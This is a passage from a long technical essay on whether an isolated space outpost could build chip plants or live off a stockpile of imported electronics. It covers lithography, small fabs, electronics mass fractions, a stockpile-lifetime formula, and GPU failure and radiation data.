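Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has an area of 8.14 square centimetres and needs roughly 80 patterned layers, so one machine would take about 23 days to write it. A million machines, roughly the number Byrnes has in mind, could write some 16 million H100s a year if nothing went wrong.

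However, the dose in the example is too low for such fine patterns. It delivers only about 190 electrons to a square ten nanometres across, and because electrons arrive at random, the number varies by about 7% from one square to the next. In a chip with tens of billions of transistors, some squares would receive far too few or too many. Printing such patterns reliably requires a larger dose, which lengthens the writing time in proportion.

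Electrons repel each other, so raising the current in a single beam blurs the spot. Many-beam machines instead spread the current over many beams. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells machines with about 262,000 beams to companies that make masks. Each machine's total current is about one microampere, a hundred times the current in the example. At that current, the square centimetre takes 30 seconds, the 30 layers take 15 minutes, and the accelerator takes between five and six hours. Covering a standard 300-millimetre wafer once would still take almost six hours, whereas an optical scanner exposes more than 100 wafers an hour.

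An outpost would have trouble making the shutters. Each of the 262,000 beams needs its own, and IMS builds them as tiny electrodes on a plate controlled by integrated circuits. A plant that can make only simple chips couldn't make that plate, so the outpost would have to import one from Earth. A single-beam writer is much easier to copy, but it also needs good electronics. When Zeloof converted a commercial electron microscope into a writer, his control circuit could place the beam at only 4,096 positions along each axis. He found this far too coarse and wanted at least 262,144.

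Commercial history partly supports Byrnes. The Dutch company Mapper spent almost two decades developing a many-beam machine for writing directly on wafers and went bankrupt in 2018. Manufacturers had little use for a slow machine when they could buy fast ones, so Mapper's failure is weak evidence about whether a slow one would be good enough for an outpost.

### Small plants and what they buy

The 7-tonne figure for the electronics plant in the NASA seed comes from a single sentence in *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, which also gives a power draw of perhaps 20 kilowatts. The paper cites a 1980 personal communication from someone named Meylink for both numbers and doesn't list the plant's machines. In principle the plant, like the rest of the factory, would buy nothing. But before laser finishing, the factory's castings would be accurate only to about a tenth of a millimetre, and a lithography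 machine has to position a wafer at least a hundred times more precisely. The estimate is best read as an informed guess by one or more engineers.

Plants built since then make the guess look less strange. Japan's Minimal Fab, developed at the national research institute AIST, makes chips on wafers half an inch across. Slides from AIST show about 15 kinds of station, including furnaces, etchers, a sputtering machine and a packaging line. Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe tools 294 millimetres wide, 450 deep and 1,440 high, so fifteen would take up about two square metres of floor. The line needs no clean room, because only the small space around each wafer has to stay clean. Hara and colleagues designed it to cost a thousandth as much as a large plant.

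In 2019 the line produced a working chip with around 1,000 transistors for Japan's space agency. According to JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), a circuit engineer ran the machines himself. AIST had stored the whole recipe as software, so running it took no special skills. This is the best evidence against Lee's argument, at least for chips of this size, because it shows that developers can build the know-how for a fixed process into the machines. But AIST's specialists first had to work out the recipe, and running a machine takes less knowledge than repairing one.

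The Minimal Fab also depends heavily on other companies. The trade journal Nanoindustry reports that a laser cuts its wafers out of standard ones, so someone else has already purified the silicon and grown the crystal. AIST's slides list a commercial photoresist and developer. SemiMedia, a trade news site, says that 140 Japanese companies and organisations developed the system together. An outpost could bring the finished design, but it would still need a way to make what those partners contributed.

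The American company InchFab had trouble with wafers for the same reason. TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* describes chip plants the size of a shipping container that cost $5 million to $15 million. InchFab began with one-inch wafers, which it had to cut by hand from larger ones, and eventually settled on four-inch wafers. Its founder, Mitchell Hsing, says lithography is the main limitation.

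A very simple chip can be made in a home workshop with little equipment. Zeloof bought broken machines on eBay and repaired them, according to *Student Creates First Homebrew Dual Differential Amplifier IC*. His first chip, in 2018, had six transistors. His second had 100, with 10-micrometre features, the same scale as Intel's first processor. He worked with impure chemicals and no clean room. But he bought his wafers, at $45 for a pack of 25, with the gate insulation and the silicon layer for the gates already in place. That spared him the most delicate step and most of the aggressive cleaning chemicals.

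Zeloof made 15 copies of his second chip in his garage. At least one worked completely, and in two others about 80% of the transistors worked. Testing was slow, so there may have been more working chips. If only one in 15 was perfect, about 97% of the transistors worked, and at that rate a chip with 1,000 transistors would almost never work. The 8051 microcontroller has 2,200 logic gates, or some 8,800 transistors at four per gate. For even 40% of such chips to work, 99.99% of the transistors would have to be good. A small plant making them would need a transistor failure rate about 300 times lower than Zeloof's, and a plant making accelerators would need a far lower rate still.

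Students at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to make Zeloof's approach repeatable through a project called Hacker Fab. Hakim (2023), in *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab*, reports that their lab cost $70,000 and that making a chip takes ten hours. A team with similar aims (Hacker Fab, 2024) reports that the Carnegie Mellon effort took $100,000 and two years of student work. The project's build instructions list a home-made furnace and a machine for spreading resist at $200 each, and a metal evaporator at $15,000. According to Hacker Fab, there were seven such labs by March 2026. These labs are weak evidence that written instructions are enough, because new groups can ask the old ones for help.

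The project's lithography machine is cheap, but it depends on parts from an expensive industry. Its frame is printed plastic, and its moving stage uses brass rods, steel balls and stretch cord. Gonzalez and colleagues found that its movements repeated to within 0.15 to 0.4 micrometres. The other parts are bought ready-made. A Texas Instruments projector supplies the pattern, a commercial camera watches the chip, a microcontroller costing about $5 drives the motors, and a personal computer runs software that finds the alignment marks. The projector contains a chip covered with tiny movable mirrors, which is far harder to make than anything the machine can print. The projector was often out of stock, and the team had to work out how to use a different one.

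Metzger and colleagues accept this dependence for the first lithography machines on the Moon. One projector can pattern a great many chips, so little has to be imported. But a lunar chip plant can't outlast its projectors until the Moon can make something to replace them.

Fab2, the company that Zeloof founded with the chip designer Jim Keller, comes closest to building all its own tools. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that the company, with about 84 employees, designs and makes its own pumps, valves, gas lines, vacuum chambers and lithography machines. It writes its patterns with electron beams and aims to mass-produce complete small plants. If 84 people can build these tools, the machinery behind a simple chip must be far less complicated than one would guess from ASML's 5,000 suppliers. The company still has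 to get its silicon, resist and control chips from elsewhere. Its progress is also hard to judge because, as Reyes notes, it has published no yields or process specifications.

Work in orbit has not reached chip-making. Besxar, a company in Washington, wants to use the vacuum of space in place of a clean room. On 5 July 2026 a Falcon 9 booster carried two of its canisters to an altitude of about 71 miles and brought them back within about 11 minutes. Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX* reports that the canisters let in the vacuum while keeping out contaminants, and that the wafers inside came back without visible damage. The wafers had been finished on Earth, and Nexithon Technologies' *Besxar's Orbital Bet* (2026) states that nothing was manufactured on the flight.

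Other companies are working on crystals. Space Forge, a British company that makes semiconductor materials in space, signed an agreement with Texas A&M University System partly for its clean rooms on the ground, according to Semiconductor Today's *Space Forge selects Texas A&M University System as manufacturing base*. Semiconductor Today's *Starlab secures payload reservation from Elethron* reports that Elethron has reserved room for an automated crystal-growing machine on Starlab, a planned space station. This work could eventually help an outpost purify and grow crystals, the steps that small plants on Earth skip. For now, the companies bring their machines from Earth and expect to send the crystals back.

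### A demonstration that would settle it

A convincing test would put a small chip plant and a general workshop in a closed building with raw silicon, common metals and a stock of chemicals. The organisers would record the mass and type of everything added afterwards. Robots directed by an AI would do the work without help from chip engineers. The plant would have to purify the silicon, grow its own crystals and turn them into microcontrollers of about 10,000 transistors, with enough working chips to be useful.

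The workshop would then build a second set of chip-making tools that ran on those microcontrollers, and use those tools to make the same chip. This is the hardest part of the test, and none of the small plants described here has done it. It would also show whether the plant could replace its own worn parts, which a cut-off outpost would eventually have to do.

Lee's worry about know-how could be tested more cheaply. The organisers could misadjust several machines in a small working plant, then hand the plant over to an AI that had never been trained on it and had only the manuals. If the AI got the plant making good chips again within a few months, unwritten knowledge would be a modest obstacle for chips of this kind. The result would not apply to accelerators, which would need their own test.

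The record of deliveries would answer Marinko. If the second set of tools needed only a short list of imports, such as resist and a few precision parts, an outpost could store enough to last a long time. If each new tool kept needing materials and components that nobody had planned for, the sceptics would be right that a chip plant needs most of an economy behind it.

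## How much industry a tonne of imported electronics supports

Until an outpost has a working chip plant, its imported electronics limit how large it can grow and how long it can run. The limit depends mostly on the electronics fraction, the share of a machine's mass that is imported electronics. A tonne of electronics is enough for 20 tonnes of machines if the fraction is 5%, and for 2,000 tonnes if it is 0.05%.

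### The electronics fraction

Metzger and colleagues' list of first-generation machines has the most useful published figures because it gives the mass of the electronics separately.

| Machine | Number | Mass of each without electronics | Electronics in each | Electronics fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 1 | 2,000 kg | None listed | – |
| Excavator | 5 | 70 kg | 19 kg | 21% |
| Chemical plant | 2 | 733 kg | 30 kg | 4% |
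| Metals refinery | 1 | 1,019 kg | 19 kg | 2% |
| Solar cell maker | 1 | 169 kg | 19 kg | 10% |
| Small printer | 4 | 169 kg | 19 kg | 10% |
| Large printer | 4 | 300 kg | 19 kg | 6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3 | 135 kg | 15 kg | 10% |

The electronics add up to 390 kilograms in about 7.7 tonnes of machines, or 5%. This figure is rough. A 70-kilogram excavator and a one-tonne refinery are both given 19 kilograms of electronics, which looks like a standard allowance rather than the result of designing each control box. The power station is given no electronics, although it has to convert and distribute power. If 5% of its mass were electronics, the overall fraction would be a little over 6%.

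Electrical waste on Earth provides an independent check on the 5% figure. Circuit boards make up about 4% of the mass of discarded electrical equipment according to *Toxic footprint and materials profile of electronic components in printed circuit boards* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2022), and about 3% according to *Morphology, Phase and Chemical Analysis of Leachate after Bioleaching Metals*. That waste includes many refrigerators and washing machines, which, like pumps and furnaces, are mostly metal with a small control board. So 5% is plausible if "electronics" means boards and the components on them.

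Importing motors too would make the imported share much higher. Metzger and colleagues have Earth supply the motors, cameras and sensors for the early robots. Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026), in *Draft*, studied 49 published robot designs. They estimated that actuators, which combine a motor with its gears, bearings and housing, make up a median of 54% of a humanoid robot's mass and 45% of a four-legged robot's. Importing the actuators for the three robots in the table would add about 240 kilograms and raise the imported share to 8%. If actuators made up as much of the excavators' mass as they do of a four-legged robot's, the imported share would reach 11%.

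Actuators matter more as robots multiply. At 150 kilograms each, the 100,000 robots at the end of the plan's fast version would weigh 15,000 tonnes. Their actuators would weigh about 8,000 tonnes, a fifth of the 40,000-tonne industry, which would match the 20% that Metzger attributes to the 1980 NASA seed. An outpost that expects to run short should therefore learn to make motors early, even heavy and inefficient ones. Motors are mostly iron and wire, and only the circuit that drives them needs chips.

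### Shipping only the chips

Most of a circuit board's mass is not silicon either. Huang and colleagues measured the metals in 50 kinds of component from the boards of discarded household appliances and computers. Heat sinks were about 63% aluminium and relays about 70% iron. Even the logic chips were about 61% copper, presumably because the samples included the metal leads and packaging around the silicon.

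Importing only chips would cut the imported share from 5% to 0.5% if chips are a tenth of the electronics' mass, as Metzger and colleagues assume. If chips were only a hundredth of the mass, the share would be 0.05%. Nobody has measured this fraction for a lunar factory, so 0.05% only illustrates what might be possible. At that share, the first landing could include 3.9 kilograms of chips for 20 machines, or nearly 200 grams per machine. That seems ample for controllers and sensors, which need chips of a gram or less, but high-power transistors might use it up quickly.

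The smaller figures also apply only if the outpost can mount, connect and seal bare chips itself. Marinko asks whether there is a credible way to package semiconductors with only inorganic materials, since packages are usually plastic and many sites have little carbon. If there isn't, the outpost has to import finished packages or the resin to make them.

A low electronics fraction can be misleading when the machines are crude. The second generation in the Metzger plan does the same work with machines 2.5 times as heavy. If the mass of electronics stayed the same, the fraction would fall from 5% to about 2%, but the outpost would get no more digging or printing out of each kilogram of electronics.

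### How long a stockpile lasts

The formula below, for a cut-off outpost, is an original calculation and not a published result.

Suppose the outpost starts with a mass of *M*0 and grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, so that after *t* years its mass is *M*0e^(*gt*). Doubling every year corresponds to a *g* of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If *f* is the electronics fraction, new machines use *fgM*0e^(*gt*) tonnes of electronics a year. If *d* is the loss rate, the share of working electronics that fails beyond repair each year, repairs use another *fdM*0e^(*gt*). Together they drain the stockpile at a yearly rate of

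*f*(*g* + *d*)*M*0e^(*gt*)

Adding up this drain from the cutoff to year *T* gives the total used. The stockpile *S* runs out when the total equals *S*:

*f*(*g* + *d*)*M*0(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g* = *S*

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gS*/(*f*(*g* + *d*)*M*0))

Without growth, the drain is a constant *fdM*0 tonnes a year, so the stockpile lasts

*T* = *S*/(*fdM*0)

A 100-tonne outpost with an electronics fraction of 5% has five tonnes of electronics in its machines. At a loss rate of 5% a year, 250 kilograms of that fails each year, so a separate stockpile of 10 tonnes would last 40 years if the outpost didn't grow. The loss rate is a round assumption, since failure rates vary widely between devices.

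If the outpost doubles every year, the stockpile lasts about 1.5 years. The first doubling uses five tonnes of electronics for new machines and about 0.4 tonnes for repairs. The next would need twice as much, but only 4.6 tonnes remain, so growth stops when the outpost weighs about 290 tonnes.

The closest published counterpart is in Marinko (2026), *What the Comments Taught Me*. Alex Tolley had suggested a factory ship that carries the parts it can't make, called vitamin parts, and builds simpler probes at each star. Marinko replied that the number of generations possible is the stock of vitamin parts divided by the amount each copy needs. The outpost here has ten tonnes and each copy needs five, so it could make two copies, which would bring it to 300 tonnes. Repairs account for the missing ten tonnes or so.

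Faster growth doesn't raise this limit. In Metzger and colleagues' scenario, each set of machines makes up to two new sets a year, which would triple the industry annually. At that pace, the outpost would use up the 10-tonne stockpile in just under a year, again reaching about 290 tonnes.

The table shows how the same 10 tonnes would last with different imported shares. It treats everything imported as failing at 5% a year.

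| What the outpost imports | Imported share | Lasts without growth | Lasts if doubling yearly | Final mass if doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the NASA seed can't make, on Metzger's estimate | 20% | 10 years | 0.6 years | 150 t |
| Electronics and actuators | 11% | 18 years | 0.9 years | 180 t |
| Complete electronics | 5% | 40 years | 1.5 years | 290 t |
| Chips, at a tenth of the electronics' mass | 0.5% | 400 years | 4.3 years | 1,960 t |
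| Chips, at a hundredth of the electronics' mass | 0.05% | 4,000 years | 7.6 years | 18,800 t |

The longest times without growth show that the number of spares would no longer be the main problem for a small outpost importing only chips. These times are not predictions, because no chip would survive 4,000 years on a shelf.

### Why a bigger stockpile buys so little time

If complete electronics make up 5% of the machines' mass, increasing the stockpile from 10 tonnes to 100 tonnes extends the period of yearly doubling from 1.5 years to about 4.3 years. The outpost ends at just over 1,960 tonnes. The tenfold increase adds less than three years because each doubling uses about as much electronics as all the earlier ones combined, plus the five tonnes in the original machines. Each further year of doubling requires a stockpile about twice as large.

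Cutting the electronics fraction tenfold has the same effect as a tenfold larger stockpile, since only the ratio *S*/*f* appears in the formula, but it requires less freight. An outpost importing complete electronics would need 1,000 tonnes to match 10 tonnes of chips at an electronics fraction of 0.05%. Launching the extra 990 tonnes would cost about $13 billion at today's price for a full Falcon 9 load, assuming four tonnes in low Earth orbit for each tonne landed.

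Borgue and Hein found diminishing gains in launch cost as a self-copying probe makes more of its own parts. The probe becomes cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after 7 copies if it can make 75% of its mass, after 5 copies at 80% and after 4 at 90%. But with a fixed stockpile of imports, the gains increase. A tonne of imports is enough for 5 tonnes of machines if local industry makes 80% of their mass, 10 tonnes at 90% and 100 tonnes at 99%.

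The loss rate has almost no effect on how long a stockpile lasts during rapid growth. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the 10-tonne stockpile would still last nearly 1.5 years under yearly doubling, because new machines use nearly all the electronics. For an outpost that stayed the same size, the same change would cut the stockpile's life from 40 years to 20.

### Growing, then holding

An outpost could also grow for a few months and then use the rest of its stockpile for repairs. Growing to 150 tonnes at the same pace as an outpost that keeps doubling takes about seven months and uses 2.7 tonnes of electronics. The remaining 7.3 tonnes would maintain the outpost at that size for nearly 20 years.

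The outpost would also keep running after its spares ran out. At a loss rate of 5% a year, the working part would shrink gradually, as long as robots could move surviving electronics from broken machines to sound ones. The last column shows when it would fall back to 100 tonnes.

| Size at which growth stops | Stockpile empty after | Back to 100 tonnes after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 t (no growth) | 40 years | 40 years |
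| 150 t | 20 years | 28 years |
| 200 t | 10 years | 24 years |
| 250 t | 4.5 years | 23 years |
| 290 t (grows until empty) | 1.5 years | 23 years |

On these assumptions, growth doesn't change the total work the electronics can support. A part that fails at 5% a year lasts 20 years on average, whichever machine it is in, and the outpost has enough parts for 300 tonnes of machines. That gives 6,000 tonne-years of machinery under every plan in the table. An outpost that grows gets more of those tonne-years early than one that holds its size.

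If an outpost needs a minimum size to function, growing is wasteful because many machines will still work when the outpost becomes too small to keep itself going. That favours holding. But spares can deteriorate in storage, which favours putting them to work sooner.

The strongest reason to hold is to gain time to build a chip plant. The plan of Metzger and colleagues takes 12 years. An outpost that grew to 200 tonnes would run out of spares after ten years, whereas one that stopped at 150 tonnes would have about eight years to spare. In the slow version of their plan, the industry pauses manufacturing to run experiments, develop technology or let the robots catch up on assembly. A cut-off outpost could do the same, but without help from Earth it might need much longer than 12 years.

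### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the stockpile as a single material, although spares of one kind can't replace another. Suppose motor controllers make up a fifth of both the installed electronics and the spares in the 100-tonne outpost, but fail at 10% a year while everything else fails at 5%. The spare controllers then run out after 20 years instead of 40, when four tonnes of other spares are still unused. If the planners had known the failure rates, they could have packed more controllers and fewer other parts, and the same 10 tonnes would have lasted 33 years.

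Rare parts need a proportionally larger margin of spares than common ones. If the outpost uses ten copies of a special sensor and 5% fail each year, it should expect 20 failures in 40 years. Because failures are random, it would need about 28 spares to be 95% sure of having enough. For a part with 10,000 expected failures, a margin of under 2% gives the same confidence. Using one standard controller in every machine is therefore an easy way to make a stockpile last longer.

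Bulk parts can fail too. Marinko points out that a speck of oxide a micrometre across can start a crack in a steel bearing, and that steel and molten rock may not separate cleanly in weak gravity. Unless robots can recover the electronics from broken machines, the loss rate has to include every mechanical breakdown. If an outpost retired its machines every two years, as in the Metzger plan, and didn't recover the electronics, it would use five tonnes of electronics each time to maintain 100 tonnes of machines, and its 10-tonne stockpile would last four years.

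Better design can reduce the mass the outpost has to import. The five small excavators in the first landing carry 95 kilograms of electronics between them. Replacing them with one excavator of the same total frame mass and a single 19-kilogram control box would save 76 kilograms, about a fifth of the electronics in the whole landing, but one breakdown would then stop all the digging. Larger actuators also provide more torque per kilogram. In the trend that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to commercial models, an actuator with twice the torque is only about 59% heavier.

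The 5% figure also excludes the computers that would run a large AI model, because operators on Earth direct the first machines in the Metzger plan. An AI on site would need its own accelerators, and their number would depend on how much computing the AI needs, not on the mass of the excavators.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Estimates of the imported share range from 0.05% to 20%, a factor of 400. Engineers could narrow that range cheaply by taking apart some excavators, industrial robots and furnace controllers and weighing the chips, circuit boards, power transistors, cables and motors separately. This would replace the 19-kilogram allowance with measured weights and show how much of the electronics has to be silicon.

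Marinko has started something similar on paper. His Project Hephaistos is a detailed design for a self-copying probe, with a public list of every part the probe can't make for itself and the mass of each. A second list records the problems he has set aside. The parts list would give *f* for one complete design, but an interstellar probe has to meet different demands from a lunar mine.

A workshop test would show which of those parts an outpost could make. Engineers could try to build a working motor controller and a motor from simulated regolith and a crate of bare chips, then weigh anything else they had to bring in. If the extra parts weighed more than the chips, the 0.05% case would not yet be achievable.

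Loss rates need a different kind of test, because planners could not work out what to pack from an average across all electronics. A few dozen mining robots would have to work in abrasive dust for several years while engineers recorded which part failed each time and whether the robots could repair it. The same trial would show how often a mechanical breakdown destroys working electronics.

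## How long electronics last in use and in storage

Once a 100-tonne outpost has stopped growing, a 10-tonne stockpile would sustain it for 40 years at a loss rate of 5% a year, or for 200 years at 1%, provided the spares kept that long. Both rates are plausible for some kinds of electronics, depending on the chip, its temperature and how the outpost treats it.

### Three ways to lose a chip

Some chips fail at random, when a flaw that the factory's tests missed gives way or a voltage spike destroys a circuit. The risk stays about the same from year to year, so a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail this way than a new one.

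Wear-out becomes more likely with use. The main mechanisms are:

- Electromigration: current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks.
- Bias temperature instability: voltage and heat trap charge in a transistor's gate insulation, and the transistor switches more slowly.
- Hot-carrier damage: fast electrons injure the insulation at one end of the transistor.
- Dielectric breakdown: defects build up in the gate insulation until current breaks through.
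- Solder fatigue: the chip and its board expand by different amounts as they warm and cool, and the joints between them crack.

Chips also age on the shelf, though the silicon hardly changes. Tin solder reacts with copper to form a brittle layer, and the pins oxidise until new solder no longer sticks to them. Pure tin can grow fine whiskers that short neighbouring pins, and in the cold it can crumble into a grey powder, a process called tin pest. Electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the power supply on many boards, dry out and lose the oxide film that insulates them. Plastic packages absorb moisture, which boils during soldering and can crack the package. Flash memory, where a microcontroller keeps its program, leaks charge, and makers typically guarantee the data for only 10 to 20 years.

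The weakest parts in new equipment fail almost at once. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) tracked the GPUs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A GPU error occurred somewhere in the machine every nine minutes on average while engineers were still testing it and replacing bad parts, compared with every 1.4 hours in normal operation.

### Failures per billion hours

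Engineers measure random failure in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. Take a controller with 50 chips at 100 FIT each, and suppose that it stops if any one of them fails. The board then has 5,000 FIT, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly failure rate is

5,000 × 8,760 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.044, or about 4.4%

That is close to the 5% assumed for the outpost above. But 100 FIT is a cautious figure for a simple chip, and many makers quote 10 or less. At 10 FIT, the board's failure rate would be 0.44% a year.

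These quoted figures come from short, hot tests. A maker might run 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C and convert the result to a normal temperature with the Arrhenius formula:

speed-up = e^[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*1 − 1/*T*2)]

*T*1 is the normal absolute temperature, *T*2 the test temperature, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *E* the energy barrier of the process that causes the failure. With the customary 0.7 electronvolts for *E*, the test ages chips about 78 times faster than use at 55°C. If no chip fails, the maker can state with 60% confidence that the failure rate is below about 12 FIT. Each chip has then aged the equivalent of nine years, so the figure doesn't cover year 30.

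### Accelerators in large clusters

AI accelerators run hotter and carry far more transistors than controllers, and their owners have published much better data. The most quoted numbers come from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. During 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Together, these two causes account for about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs. If each of these faults had destroyed a GPU, half of the GPUs would have been gone in seven or eight years.

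Many such faults do no permanent damage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that operators recorded 17 failures among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days. For each of the ten failures identified by the GPUs' own fault codes, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

The share of failures that a restart fixes varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it could fix 73%. The other 77% of failures at ByteDance weren't necessarily permanent, since some may have needed only a reset or a new cable.

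*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The GPUs' processors or memory caused 213 of the 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about three such interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, a third of the Llama 3 rate. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which an outpost could do only while it had spares.

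The Delta study is the best evidence on permanent loss because it counts replacements. Over 895 days, its 448 A100 GPUs had 14,821 critical errors, and operators replaced four GPUs. Its 608 newer H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and operators replaced two. That is a loss of about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. With so few replacements, the true rates could be as high as about 0.9% and 3%. Conditions were also mild, since liquid cooling kept the GPUs at around 40°C on average and they were busy only about half the time.

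The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for nearly seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss rate of 0.3 a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That rate is almost certainly too high. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses Titan's records and finds that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs failed at least once. Dividing those failures by the more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation covered in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* gives a rate nearer 0.04 a year.

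Many of the Titan supercomputer's failures came from a resistor on its GPU boards that lacked protection against sulphur, which allowed silver sulphide to form on it. Failures began to climb in late 2015, three years into the machine's life, and peaked in 2016. Every spare in a stockpile bought in one batch could have a similar hidden defect.

| Cluster | GPUs and period | Events | Yearly events per 100 GPUs |
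|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 for 54 days | 220 interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 213 interruptions from GPUs or their memory | 3 |
| Lablup | 504 for 55 days | 10 faults with a GPU error code | 13 |
| Titan | 19,319 for up to 7 years | 4,220 first failures | 4 |
| Delta, A100 | 448 for 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.4 |
| Delta, H100 | 608 for 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.8 |

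An accelerator also needs a working server around it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as seeing hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If IBM counted servers with eight GPUs each, that is 3 to 7.5 failures a year per 100 GPUs. An outpost would have no vendor to make repairs, so a failed power supply could idle eight working accelerators until a robot fixed it.

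Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong answers. Google estimated that such silent errors occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. An outpost would have to repeat some calculations on different chips and compare the results, which would use part of its computing power.

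### What the Moon adds

Radiation harms chips in two ways. A steady dose builds up charge in the insulating layers and slowly degrades the transistors. Single particles can flip bits or cause latch-up, a fault in which a large current burns out the chip unless the power is cut quickly. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes the behaviour of ordinary commercial chips under radiation as uncertain and dependent on the workload.

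The steady radiation dose on the Moon is low. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 13 micrograys an hour in silicon, or about 12 rads a year. A large solar storm could add a hundred rads or more to a thinly shielded chip within days.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports radiation tests for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI data centres in orbit. Google ran AI software on a Trillium TPU, one of its own AI chips, in a proton beam. The chip's memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads. One chip received 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, without any permanent failure from the dose.

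Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expected a dose of about 150 rads a year in low Earth orbit behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium. At that rate, 2,000 rads would take 13 years to build up, compared with about 170 years at the Moon's steady rate. The beam also caused a silent error about every 17 rads, or roughly nine per chip each year in orbit. The researchers think this error rate is probably acceptable for running a finished model, but want more study of its effect on training.

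The beam contained only protons. Cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei such as iron, which deposit far more energy in a chip and are the main latch-up danger. Earth's magnetic field turns many of them away from low orbits, but the Moon has no such protection. The tests are therefore good evidence that the steady dose won't destroy accelerators, but only weak evidence about latch-up on the lunar surface.

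Burying electronics deep enough would remove most of the radiation problem. Half a metre of regolith stops nearly all solar particles. But cosmic rays hit the soil and release neutrons, which also flip bits and are most plentiful within the first metre or so. Earth's atmosphere puts about a kilogram of air above every square centimetre of ground, and matching that mass takes about six metres of regolith.

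Temperature may do more harm than radiation. Near the Moon's equator, the surface swings between about 120°C at noon and below −170°C before dawn, once every 29.5 days. By a common rule of thumb, the damage to solder joints in each cycle grows with the square of the temperature swing. A board that survives 1,000 cycles of a standard test between −40°C and 125°C would then last about 300 lunar days, or 24 years, without heating or cooling. The rule may underestimate the damage at such extreme cold. A metre down, the soil stays near −20°C.

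Flights have so far added little evidence about how long GPUs last in orbit. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that the first H100 used in space ran workloads such as training nanoGPT, a small language model. This shows that a powerful GPU can work in orbit, but one chip is almost useless for estimating a loss rate. Even a full year without a fault would rule out only yearly loss rates above about 95%, at 95% confidence. Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a 72-GPU system in 2027, which would provide a larger sample, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*.

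An outpost could import radiation-hardened chips for its motor controllers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that SpaceX's Starlink satellites use hardened versions of some chips, and that hardened parts cost more, perform worse and lag several generations behind. These drawbacks are minor for a pump controller but serious for an accelerator.

### Voyager and other survivors

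NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977, and their computers have run ever since with very few faults. In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to one chip that held about 3% of the memory in one computer, and moved the affected code elsewhere. People reasonably cite the probes as proof that electronics can last half a century in space.

Voyager's long life is weak evidence of how long modern chips will last, however. NASA chose and tested the probes' parts individually and gave each probe duplicate computers. Their transistors were micrometres across, with thick insulation and small currents. The transistors in a modern accelerator have insulation a few atoms thick, and the chip may draw 700 watts through a package with thousands of tiny joints. Newer chips aren't less reliable in every way, though. Delta's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable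 memory errors per GPU as its older A100s, but far fewer faults in the rest of the hardware.

Old electronics that still work are also a biased sample, because people notice the 1985 computer that still starts up in someone's attic but not the thousands that owners threw away.

Lifetime purchases are Earth's closest equivalent to an outpost's stockpile. When a chipmaker discontinues a part, the owners of aircraft, power stations or weapons may buy all they ever expect to need and store it for decades. The international standard IEC 62435 covers this kind of storage and recommends dry, sealed conditions. The industry ordinarily promises a much shorter shelf life of at least 12 months in a sealed moisture-proof bag. That figure mainly concerns whether the chip will still solder properly, so it doesn't indicate when the chip will fail.

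This practice is fair evidence that rugged parts keep for about 20 years. It is much weaker evidence for accelerators, which have large packages, many fine joints and memory stacked beside the processor. Laboratories also can't easily simulate 50 years of storage. Heat speeds up the growth of brittle layers in solder but prevents tin pest, so an oven test would miss the most likely failure at −20°C. Adding a little lead, bismuth or antomony to the tin largely prevents tin pest, but the people packing the stockpile need to know this in advance.

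### Making a stock last

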